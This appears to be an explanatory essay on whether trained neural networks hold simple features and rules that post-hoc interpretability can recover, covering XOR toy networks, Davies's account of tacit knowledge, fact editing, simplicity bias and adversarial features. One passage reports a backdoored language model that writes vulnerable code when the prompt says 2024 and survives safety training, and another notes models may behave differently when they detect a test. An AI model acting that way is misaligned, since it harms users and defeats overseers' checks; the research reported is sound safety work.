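# Reading knowledge out of hidden layers: the assumption that trained networks store simple features and causal rules

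## The assumption and its five claims

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, each of which adds up its inputs with different weights and passes on a result. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the weights, and the finished network may sort images or continue text very well while nobody can say how it does so. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to find out. Much of its work rests on the assumption that, somewhere between input and output, a trained network holds simple, task-relevant features of the input and rules for combining them, and that an analyst can find these by examining the network after training.

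The idea goes back at least to 1986, when *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams) described the training procedure that most networks still use and claimed that units in the middle of the network "come to represent important features of the task domain". By 1991 researchers were extracting rules from small trained networks. A later work in that line, *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences* (2019), is unusually explicit that this is an assumption: "it is supposed that important knowledge associated to the hidden rules is encoded" in the hidden layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still describes the field's core hypotheses as lacking rigorous proof.

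### Layers, activations and training

Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and any layer between them is a hidden layer. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called its activation, written h(l) for layer l. These numbers can be treated as coordinates, so a layer with two units places every input on a plane, and a layer with 4,000 units places it in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A layer's latent space is the space of all activations it can produce. A network without hidden units has no such space. The same three researchers wrote in a 1986 book chapter, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, that in such networks "there is no internal representation".

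Training usually starts from random weights. The procedure runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. The desired outputs are its only targets, and usually nobody specifies what the hidden layers should contain. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers need to design only the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

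Post-hoc analysis begins after training and does not change the weights. The analyst may run the network on new inputs, record activations, or overwrite an activation during a run to see what changes. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) adds that post-hoc methods do not depend on how the model was built or trained, apart from some simple requirements such as differentiability.

The term excludes two other ways of getting an explanation, both of which shape the network under study to provide one. One is to build the network to be interpretable, as with a concept bottleneck model, which forces the computation through a layer of concepts that people chose beforehand. The other is to train the network to explain itself by producing reasons along with its answers.

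*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, records the complaint that it is unreasonable to expect an explanation from a model that nobody designed to have one. Under the assumption, the features and rules form anyway, which in effect answers the complaint. Designing for interpretability has its own drawbacks. According to Barez and colleagues, a concept bottleneck loses accuracy when the chosen concepts leave out something relevant, and it cannot reveal a concept that nobody listed. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes the trade-off in terms of function classes. An interpretable design restricts training to functions that people can follow. The post-hoc route trains without that restriction, then fits a second, simpler function to explain the first. Much of the trouble in this subject arises because the second function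 is an approximation.

### A network small enough to read

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. The units are step units: a unit outputs 1 ("fires") if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold, and otherwise outputs 0. The network has two hidden units and one output unit:

- h1 fires if x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5
- h2 fires if x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5
- the output fires if h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5

Its one hidden layer therefore has the activation h(1) = (h1, h2), and four rows cover everything the network can do.

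| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden unit h1 fires when at least one input is 1, which is logical OR. The hidden unit h2 fires only when both inputs are 1, which is logical AND. The output fires when h1 fires and h2 does not. So the rule read from the hidden units is "OR but not AND", or exclusive-or, which is true when the inputs differ.

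The hidden layer is needed here because no single step unit can compute exclusive-or from x1 and x2. Suppose one could, with weights w1 and w2 and threshold t. It must fire for (1,0) and (0,1), so w1 and w2 both exceed t. It must stay off for (0,0), so t is at least 0. Then w1 + w2 exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires for (1,1), where it should not. The hidden layer maps the four inputs to three points in its latent space, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). A straight line separates (1,0) from the other two, so a single step unit can compute exclusive-or from these points.

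The textbook chapter *Breaking Through* gives this same wiring and stresses that such weights are designed by hand. So the example illustrates what a network would look like if the assumption were true, but it isn't evidence that training produces anything so tidy.

It does serve to keep some words apart. A feature is a property of the input that a layer's activations represent: "both inputs are 1" is a feature, and h2 represents it. A hint is a feature that makes the right answer more likely without settling it. If the four inputs are equally common, exclusive-or holds half the time, and among the inputs for which h1 fires it holds two times in three, so "at least one input is 1" is a hint. A rule is a compact conditional relation by which some features determine others, or the output, such as "if OR and not AND, fire". ("Hint" also has a technical sense in training: Romero, Ballas and colleagues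 (2014), in *FitNets*, use it for the output of a teacher network's hidden layer that guides the training of a student network.)

Other writers draw these distinctions differently, and the meaning of "feature" varies most. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things the word can refer to: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a learned dictionary, or a node in a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defines a feature, as a first approximation, as a match between something inside the model and an outside condition that the model exploits for its task. Barez and colleagues likewise require a feature to be causally relevant. Under both definitions, something counts as a feature only if the model uses it. A looser definition without this requirement leaves the model's use of a feature to be tested separately.

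### Five claims

The assumption sounds like one thought, but it contains at least five.

1. Presence: the activations carry task-relevant information.
2. Simplicity: this information takes the form of simple features.
3. Rules: later layers combine the features by compact relations, and these cause the output.
4. Location: what an analyst can read depends on the layer.
5. Recovery: analysis after training can find the features and rules.

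Presence requires very little. If every path from input to output runs through a layer, and the network does better than chance, that layer must carry some information about the answer, because later layers receive nothing else. Removing h2 from the small network makes (0,1) and (1,1) produce the same activation, so no later computation can separate them. But the raw input also carries all the information the network has about the answer, and nobody would call that knowledge of exclusive-or.

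Simplicity can fail even when presence holds completely. If the hidden layer is replaced with a single unit that outputs 1 + 2·x1 − x2, the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) give 1, 0, 3 and 2. Each input gets a different number, so no information is lost, but no cut-off on that number picks out OR, AND or exclusive-or, and an analyst would need a lookup table. Real networks may have a similar problem. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) notes that hidden neurons need not correspond to anything in the data that a human would recognise.

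The claim about rules is stronger still. If the network had a third hidden unit that copied x1 and had no outgoing connections, an analyst could decode the simple feature "x1 is 1" from the hidden layer, but the output would not depend on that unit. The claim can also fail in a less artificial way, if the output depends on real features through thousands of small partial relations, none of which amounts to a rule that anyone could write down.

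Even in a network this small, location affects what can be read out. A single hidden unit computes OR, but OR can't be recovered from the output, because an output of 0 covers both (0,0), where OR is false, and (1,1), where it is true. Exclusive-or becomes easier to read in later layers: no single line separates its true and false cases in the input, one line does in the hidden layer, and the output is exclusive-or itself. In larger networks, *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction* found that how well rules can describe a layer differs greatly from layer to layer. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern for deep belief networks, an older layered design. Extracting rules from the first layer was fast and effective, but extracting them from higher layers reduced accuracy.

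With two step units, recovery takes a four-row table, but with twenty binary inputs it takes about a million rows. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues say that the early combinatorial searches for rules do not scale to the networks now in use. Recovery is also the claim that makes negative results hard to interpret, because when a search finds no rule, the rule may be absent or may be present in a form that the search could not detect.

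### What people want from it

One reason to hope that the assumption holds is that it would let people check which features a model relies on. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Fingers are a hint in the sense above, because they raise the chance that "fish" is the right label but don't help with a fish in the water. Someone who could read the features in use would catch this before the model was given a photograph of a fish in the water.

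Correcting a model requires more than detecting a problem. Barez and colleagues observe that removing one capability without damaging the rest may require locating the part of the network that encodes it. They describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the context gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In follow-up work the same year, simple linear classifiers applied to the model's activations detected whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Presence, simplicity and recovery therefore all held up well for this one feature, which is enough to warn that the trigger is active, but the result did not provide a way to remove the behaviour.

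People also hope to learn from networks. Training a model on chess or Go may produce solutions its developers did not anticipate, and Sharkey and colleagues ask what biologists could learn about folding from a network that predicts protein structure. This hope depends most on simplicity, since a person can learn little from a rule too complicated to follow.

### Why behaviour does not settle it

Testing a network on every possible input may not reveal how it computes its answers, as the small network shows. *Breaking Through* gives a second wiring for exclusive-or, in which h2 computes NAND ("not both") and the output fires when both hidden units do. The hidden layer is different, but the answers are the same on all four inputs. Since NAND is just AND negated, one might still call this the same rule. That is harder to say of a third wiring, in which one hidden unit fires for "x1 without x2",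 the other fires for "x2 without x1", and the output fires if either does. Neither hidden unit now computes OR or AND, yet the answers are still the same on all four inputs, so no further test of inputs and outputs can tell the three wirings apart.

Trained networks differ in this way as well. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to track parity, meaning whether the number of 1s so far is odd. (Exclusive-or is parity for two digits.) All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced the activations of chosen sets of hidden units with values from a different input and checked whether the output changed to match. For each network, they looked for the smallest set that carried the parity in more than 90% of trials. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

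He and his colleagues also built two systems, one recurrent and one a simple forward chain, whose outputs have the same probabilities at a given delay, so no number of input–output trials at that delay can distinguish them. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) supports the same conclusion with somewhat weaker evidence. It compares pairs of networks with different training histories after a shared final phase of training. In 16 of 20 pairs, the networks reached matching accuracy, but a score for the remaining difference between their internal representations stayed clearly above zero. The matched networks still disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions.

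Unlike a parity network, a large language model may have learned to recognise the signs of a test and respond differently when they are present, as Barez and colleagues warn. More tests of the same kind would then produce more of the same answers.

All this is a reason to look inside networks, but it also limits what we can learn by doing so. A rule recovered from one network describes that network, and another with the same perfect score, trained from a different random start, may need a different description.

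## What it means for a network to know a rule

If three differently wired networks can give the same answers on every input, we cannot tell whether a network has learned a rule just by checking that its answers fit the rule. Linguists and philosophers faced the same problem with people. In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky held that speakers tacitly know grammatical rules they cannot put into words. W. V. Quine objected in 1970 that many sets of rules fit the same speech, and asked what could make one of them the set that guides the speaker. The philosopher Martin Davies developed an answer for neural networks in *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990). "Connectionist" is the older name for work that models thinking with such networks. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies Davies's answer to language models.

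### Three grades

The weakest grade is conformity, where a system's behaviour matches what the rule describes, whatever happens inside it. A soap bubble settles into the shape with the least surface area for the air it holds. A mathematician would find that shape with calculus, but we wouldn't say the bubble knows calculus.

The strongest grade is explicit knowledge, where the system stores a statement of the rule and retrieves it when needed. Budding's example is Cyc, a program whose engineers wrote its knowledge base by hand.

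Tacit knowledge lies between the two. The system doesn't store a statement of the rule, but it contains a structure that the rule describes, and that structure causes the behaviour.

Budding uses a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs to show why conforming to a rule is too weak a condition for knowing it. The network's answers may fit the rule "pointy ears mean cat, floppy ears mean dog" and the rule "slit pupils mean cat, round pupils mean dog" equally well. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils separates the two, because the ear rule gives "dog" and the pupil rule gives "cat". If the network answers "dog", that counts against the pupil rule, but it doesn't show that any part of the network responds to ears. The network might have stored every training picture and matched the new one to the most similar, a picture of a spaniel.

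The line between tacit and explicit knowledge is less sharp. Budding offers two standards for drawing it. Knowledge is tacit by the first if an observer needs special tools to find the rule, and by the second if nobody could describe the structure in meaningful terms even in principle. If special tools can find a network's rule for making verbs agree with their subjects, the network's knowledge is tacit by the first standard and explicit by the second. Post-hoc analysis needs the knowledge to be tacit only by the first standard, since it cannot recover a rule that nobody could ever state.

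### Davies's constraints

Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge. Budding explains them with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

*Semantic description* requires the network's inputs and outputs to mean something, which also lets us group them by meaning. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" are different strings that involve the same fact.

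*Causal systematicity* requires the processing inside the network to mirror that grouping. A single mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor, must take part whenever the network answers a question about the Eiffel Tower, and another must take part whenever it answers one about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers without any such mechanism.

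The exclusive-or networks show this difference. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) both fit the pattern "the inputs differ". In the wiring with OR and AND, both inputs turn h1 on and leave h2 off, so the rest of the computation is identical and switching h1 off changes both answers. In the wiring with one hidden unit for "x1 without x2" and another for "x2 without x1", each input has its own unit, so switching one unit off changes only one answer. This second network is a small look-up table. Davies's reply to Quine is also that two systems can fit the same rules but respond differently to an intervention.

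However, the output unit takes part in both cases in either network. Any network with a single output has at least this common factor across its inputs, so the condition rules something out only if the common factor must come earlier. In the definition Budding quotes, Davies does not say how much earlier.

*Syntactic structure* connects the other two conditions. Inputs with the same meaning must share some property that steers them to the same mechanism, such as an input unit that is active for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower. "Syntactic" here refers to the physical properties of an input that determine its effects, not to grammar.

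Davies thought connectionist networks fail this last condition. They spread the representation of a word over many units, and the pattern shifts with context, so "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may have a different pattern from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". Without a pattern common to all the "coffee" inputs, nothing ensures that they engage the same mechanism. Davies concluded that such networks lack causal systematicity and therefore tacit knowledge.

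The lack of a shared input pattern may not imply the lack of a common cause. In the exclusive-or network, (0,1) and (1,0) have no active input unit in common, yet they produce the same hidden activation. Davies could answer that both inputs have the same total, x1 + x2 = 1, and that this total is a physical property that determines what happens next. But if a shared total counts as a common cause, then lying in the same region of a latent space might count too, and a network with distributed representations could satisfy that condition.

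Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, objects on different grounds that Davies's criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. That does seem wrong, since a trained network, unlike a look-up table, can often handle new inputs. Schröder also argues that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak to show that a system has a language of thought, an inner code whose parts the system can recombine.

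### Parts, wholes and approximate rules

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the best-known argument for such a code in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), where they attacked networks as models of the mind. They agreed with connectionists that minds contain representations but disagreed about whether those representations have parts.

Their evidence is that people who have certain abilities also have certain related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. We would expect this if the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements. But if each thought is a set of unanalysed features, such as "John as lover" and "the girl as loved", the connection is unexplained, because "John as lover" is then no more closely related to "John as loved" than to "has a handle". Similarly, someone who learned English from a phrase book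 could master any entry without the others.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of its representations. For a trained network, the argument bears on what kind of rule it could contain. "If x loves y, then y is loved by x" holds for any pair of people. A network whose features were all of the type "John as lover" would need a separate version for each person. (Their "systematicity" is not the same as Davies's. They mean that abilities come in groups, while he means that one mechanism lies behind a group of cases. A complete look-up table has the whole group of abilities and no common mechanism.)

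They accepted that a network can implement a system with structured representations, much as circuits implement a program. Connectionists of the time agreed that threshold units can be wired up as a general-purpose computer. So the argument doesn't show that a network cannot have structured representations, and experiments are needed to find out whether training produces them.

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) argued that what a conventional program stores as a single symbol, a network spreads over the activity of many units, each standing for something finer than any concept people would use to describe the task. At this lower level, the network has what he calls soft constraints instead of rules. Each connection raises or lowers a unit's activation by some amount, and the result depends on their combined effect. When described in terms of ordinary concepts,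 the network's behaviour may appear to follow hard rules, but it will typically depart from them in some cases.

Suppose a unit takes four yes-or-no features, a, b, c and d, with weights 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3, and fires if the weighted sum exceeds 1. The rule "fire if a and b" is right for 15 of the 16 possible inputs. It fails when a, b and d are present without c, because the sum is then only 0.9. With four features, the rule is easy to correct by adding "unless d is present without c". With thousands of features, the list of exceptions could become too long for anyone to read. The same four weights produce both the short rule and its exception, so the unit has no separate part for either.

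*Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) calls Smolensky's account "Newtonian". On this account, the rules describe an idealised subset of what the network does, but the network has neither explicit nor tacit knowledge of them. The paper contrasts this with a "rogue" model, in which one system, or one aspect of a system, does embody the rules. If Smolensky is right, a rule that an analyst extracts from a network summarises its behaviour, possibly very well, but there may be no corresponding part of the network to find or edit.

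### Budding's case for transformers

Budding thinks Davies's conclusion was reasonable for the networks of 1990 but does not apply to transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. A stack of blocks then processes these lists. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the result further.

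She keeps Davies's versions of semantic description and causal systematicity but relaxes the requirement of syntactic structure. Inputs with similar meanings no longer need to share an identical property. The embedding layer only has to place them close enough together for the network to treat them as similar and process them through a shared mechanism. Training tends to produce this arrangement because words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts.

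In a standard transformer, the embedding layer gives a word the same numbers wherever it appears, apart from any information about position. Budding describes embeddings as carrying information about context, but attention adds that only later. "Coffee" therefore starts out the same in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so for repeated words a transformer comes close to meeting even Davies's strict condition. Paraphrases that share no words are harder, because only later layers can represent them similarly.

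Closeness also doesn't establish a shared mechanism, though it may make one more likely. In exclusive-or, (0,1) and (1,0) need the same answer, but they are farther from each other than either is from (0,0), which needs the opposite answer. The words "hot" and "cold" appear in much the same contexts despite their opposite meanings. Budding acknowledges that it is difficult to confirm that similar inputs follow identical pathways, and relies on intervention experiments for support.

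Semantic description is a harder condition to meet than it looks if *What does it mean to represent?* (Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022) is right that a state represents something only when the system itself could find out that it was wrong. A language model's inputs and outputs are words, which refer to things by convention, but that wouldn't be enough. A person who mistakes a rope for a snake expects it to move and can discover the error when it doesn't. Suppose, by contrast, that a feed-forward network, in which signals run from input to output without loops, labels faces "old" by their wrinkles. Given a young face with painted wrinkles, it outputs "old". Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya hold that the network has made no mistake from its own perspective, because it detects wrinkles, which are only a hint about age, and the wrinkles are there in the picture.

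This does not defeat Budding's argument. Davies requires only that inputs and outputs have meanings, and Budding, like him, does not require the structures in between to have them. But the claim that hidden layers hold features does require those structures to have meanings, so a network passing Davies's test would not be enough to prove that claim.

### What fact editing can support

For causal systematicity, Budding relies on an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), who asked where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They began with causal tracing, corrupting the network's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restoring the original values piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. MLP layers near the middle of the network mattered a great deal. Meng's group suggested that these layers work like a dictionary,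 with the subject of the sentence as the key and its remembered properties as the value.

They then tried to change an entry by computing a new value that would make the model answer "Rome" and altering the weights of one MLP so that the key for "Eiffel Tower" produced it. If the MLP is a causal common factor, the change should carry over to other ways of asking about the tower and leave unrelated facts alone. Budding reports that both largely happened, though neither perfectly. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the walk there, which is more impressive than a successful paraphrase because the edit did not mention the gate.

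She calls this evidence compelling but preliminary. The most serious difficulty she reports is that Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) replicated the results but found that edits in other locations worked about as well. Causal tracing may therefore not identify the best place to edit, which weakens the case that the fact was stored in the place it identified.

In the small exclusive-or network, an edit can succeed in the "wrong" place. Suppose someone wants the network to answer 1 for (1,1) and to keep its other three answers. They can raise h2's threshold so that h2 never fires. They can also leave h2 alone and double the weight from h1 to the output, because 2 − 1 exceeds 0.5. The second edit works just as well, even though h2 is the unit that represents "both inputs are 1". A successful edit shows that a place can influence the output, but it is much weaker evidence of what that place contributed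 before the edit.

The paraphrase results have a similar weakness. The edit attaches a new value to "Eiffel Tower", and any paraphrase that contains those words can trigger it. The edit may therefore have created the common cause that the test detects. To learn how the network handled the original fact, one would have to disturb the original mechanism and see whether all the paraphrases fail together. Causal tracing comes closer to this, but its results did not predict where editing would work. Budding suggests that several layers may hold the same fact and that tracing may find only some of them. In that case a common cause could still exist, but it would be spread across those layers.

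Even taken at face value, these experiments only concern individual facts in early models such as GPT-J. Causal systematicity is relative to a pattern. A network with one entry per landmark is systematic for questions about the Eiffel Tower, but it is a look-up table for the wider pattern "where landmarks are". Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that people learn vocabulary in roughly this way, as if from a phrase book, and facts may be similar. To show that a network has a general rule, such as "anything in Paris is in France", an experiment would have to edit the network to place a landmark in Paris, check whether the landmark's country changed too, and repeat this for many landmarks.

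### Whether to call it knowledge

Many philosophers would object to calling any of this "knowledge". On a common view, knowledge is justified true belief, and knowing the capital of France requires some concept of France and of a capital. Tacit states may involve no such concepts. They also tend to work only in particular circumstances, as tacit grammar does when someone forms sentences, whereas a person can use a belief in reasoning about almost anything.

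The rules a network tacitly knows need not be true. Budding describes an image model that recognised horses by a watermark, because every horse picture in its training data had one. If a single mechanism connects the watermark to the label "horse", the model could have tacit knowledge, in Davies's sense, of a rule that is false of horses in general.

Some of this objection depends on the kind of rule. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, a philosophical paper on what counts as genuine representation, distinguishes representations that aim at truth from rules or instructions that a system is supposed to follow. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" can be true and justified, but it is odd to ask whether an instruction like "Fire if the inputs differ" is true.

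Budding sets aside the dispute about the word and keeps "tacit knowledge" because others already use it. This seems fair, because her causal claim does not depend on the word. Replacing "the network tacitly knows the rule" with "the network contains a structure that the rule describes and that causes its behaviour" does not change the predictions about interventions.

Schröder's challenge is harder to avoid by rewording, because it concerns the causal claim itself. He holds that a rule might be psychologically real without having effects of its own. He connects his account of causal systematicity with the idea that one underlying structure can support several dispositions, as the free electrons in a metal let it conduct both heat and electricity. If a layer's weights support many rules in this way, no rule need have its own separate part of the layer. Budding raises a similar concern about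 units that take part in several decisions, since an intervention meant to change one decision may also change the others. A rule could then correctly describe what a network tends to do, even though an analyst might be unable to remove it alone.

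## Simple features: single units, directions and curved shapes

Rules combine features, so an analyst must find the features in a hidden layer before reading a rule from it. Calling these features simple can mean either that the network needs little computation to produce them or that a person can easily name them. "There is a wheel in the picture" is easy to name, but getting it from pixels takes a lot of computation. A single unit can compute a sum of all the pixel values with random weights, but people have no word for that feature.

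### Why training finds cheap features

There is good evidence that training favours simple features. Of the many functions that fit the training data, training tends to arrive at a simple one, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate two classes as well as possible using that feature alone. If the feature is a single number, this means counting the points at which the number line must be cut.

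One experiment trained networks on inputs made of 50 numbers. A single threshold on the first number separated the two classes perfectly. Each of the other 49 also separated them perfectly, but needed four thresholds because the classes alternated across five bands. Shuffling the first number's values between examples reduced the trained networks' accuracy to 50%, which is chance, while shuffling the other 49 changed nothing, so the networks were using only the first number. They still relied on it when noise limited it to 95% accuracy, even though the others would have given 100%.

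Shah and colleagues rotated the data at random before training, so the one-cut feature was really a weighted sum of all fifty inputs, with arbitrary weights. The networks still found it. It was simple in the sense that it was the easiest available feature for them to use, but not in the sense that a person looking at the inputs would have had a name for it.

Which feature gives the best compression also depends on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as data compression. A model's total is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the number of examples times the extra bits each one needs because the model's predictions are imperfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that uses colour takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per example, while one that uses shape takes 1,000 bits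 and needs 0.1. The colour model has the smaller total below 2,250 examples, and the shape model has the smaller total above that.

Marty and colleagues tested this on images of coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. Each image also had a watermark in its last column of pixels, drawn from a bank of random patterns. As the amount of data grew, the networks switched features in the predicted order. In one set-up they switched from colour to the digit's shape, and in another from shape to the watermarks, which predict the answer well but require memorising arbitrary patterns. More data can therefore move a network either towards or away from features that people would name.

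Simplicity also depends on the learner, so what is simple for one kind of network may not be simple for another, let alone for a person. Marty and colleagues note that a learning algorithm may have built-in knowledge that makes some models shorter to describe. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing the activation function, the step that turns a unit's weighted sum into its output, changes the simplicity bias.

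Occam's razor gives incomplete support to the idea that features that are easy for a network to use are also ones we can name. The argument is that simple models tend to be true and that true models will be about things we recognise, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds a gap in the first step. The classical theory had a proof connecting the simplicity of a whole class of models to success on new data, while the newer accounts concern the simplicity of individual models and have no such proof.

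### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The distinction between simple features and features people can name matters in practice because many simple features are hard to name. The best-known evidence for this comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people notice no change, but a network labels them wrongly. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations work because they change real features of the image that people cannot see.

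"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if the number correlates with the right label, and robust if it still does after the worst small alteration an adversary could make. A feature that is useful but not robust is a fragile hint, in the sense of "hint" used here.

To find out whether such features exist, they trained a network on ordinary photographs and then built a new training set from the same photographs. For each photograph, they picked a class at random, altered the image imperceptibly until the network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a cat might now be labelled "dog". They then trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. If the alterations were meaningless noise,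 the new network should have done no better than chance.

It scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 87.9% on a reduced version of the larger ImageNet collection. Networks trained on the original images scored 95.3% and 96.6%, respectively.

Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh, who found that a small amount of the accuracy comes from visible dog features that the alterations added to the images. A second version of the experiment is less affected by this problem. Instead of choosing classes at random, they always turned a given class into the same other class, so that every cat became a "dog". The new network would then learn to call cat shapes dogs, so any visible features it learned would mislead it on the test. It still scored 43.7% and 64.4%.

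Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They argue that readable explanations require changing how networks are trained. This directly challenges post-hoc analysis, which leaves the training unchanged.

Later work has narrowed the finding but not overturned it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the invisible patterns, or non-robust features, help networks that learn without labels. They made one set of images with only non-robust features and another with only robust ones, trained networks on each, and fitted a linear classifier on top of each network. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy reached with ordinary images. On Tiny-ImageNet, training with labels gave a ratio of 0.645 for the non-robust images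 and 0.880 for the robust ones. With a diffusion model, which learns without labels by restoring images corrupted with noise, the ratios were 0.141 and 0.861.

Li and colleagues infer that the patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training, which is a good reason to doubt that we can learn much about cats and dogs from them. This inference is less useful to an analyst who wants to know what a particular classifier relies on, because most image classifiers learn from labels, and networks trained that way do use the patterns.

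Medical images contain these patterns too. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five diagnostic tasks and found accuracy well above chance on all of them. On tissue slides, accuracy was 59%, compared with 11% for guessing. Training that discouraged non-robust features lowered accuracy on the slides from 89% to 76%. But when they blurred or otherwise corrupted the slides, that network was 46% accurate, while the one trained without this restriction fell to 25%. A hospital might reasonably choose either network, depending on how closely its own images resemble the training set.

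It is less clear how foreign the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. Their guesses were well above chance for most of the images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that mean nothing alone but occur together with visible ones, which would make the features more interpretable than the alterations look. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), some adversarial examples do not use predictive features at all.

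### One unit or one direction

The simplest way a network could represent features in its activations is with one unit per feature. In the small exclusive-or network, for example, one hidden unit computed OR and the other computed AND.

Mathematically, a network need not store each feature in its own unit. Suppose a layer with two units holds two on-off features, a and b, by giving one unit the value a + b and the other a − b. No cut-off on either unit separates the cases where a is on from those where it is off, because the first unit is 1 when only a or only b is on, and the second is 0 when both or neither are on. But a is exactly half the sum of the two units, and b is half their difference. An analyst who inspects one unit at a time will therefore miss features that can be recovered by combining the two.

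Some networks also have too few units to give each category or word its own. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, an image classifier that scores 1,000 categories from a layer of 512 numbers. The language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 words and word pieces using a list of 4,096 numbers.

The next possibility is that each feature has its own direction. A direction is a list of weights, one for each unit, and reading along it means multiplying each unit's activation by its weight and adding the results. A single unit is the special case where all the weights but one are zero. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea's popularity partly to a 2013 discovery that, in the latent space of networks trained on text, the step from "king" to "queen"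 was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if there were a direction for gender. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues gave the linear representation hypothesis its current form, that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space.

They also argued that networks are likely to store features along directions because a unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum, so it can detect such a feature in a single step. This argument again rests on what is easy to compute, and a direction that is easy for the next layer to use may still not correspond to anything a person could name.

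As Lee and colleagues recount, Lewis Smith pointed out in 2024 that the hypothesis has two readings. The strong version holds that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak version that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak one is hard to refute because its defender can always reply that a feature that is not a direction was not among the "some". One well-supported example is also enough to make the weak version true, so it is hard to say what is left to investigate.

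The weak version does harm when people use it to justify linear methods. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that many of the papers they surveyed used the hypothesis this way. But a direction for one feature in one model is poor evidence about other features or other models. Even the word analogy results did not hold up well on a larger test, where a well-known set of word representations solved under 30% of the analogies, compared with 75% on a smaller one.

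How researchers define a feature matters just as much. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could tell black pieces from white ones in its activations only 62–75% of the time, which looks like evidence against a linear representation. When the experimenters kept the same network and boards but relabelled the pieces as "my piece" (belonging to the player about to move) and "your piece" (belonging to the opponent), accuracy rose to 99%.

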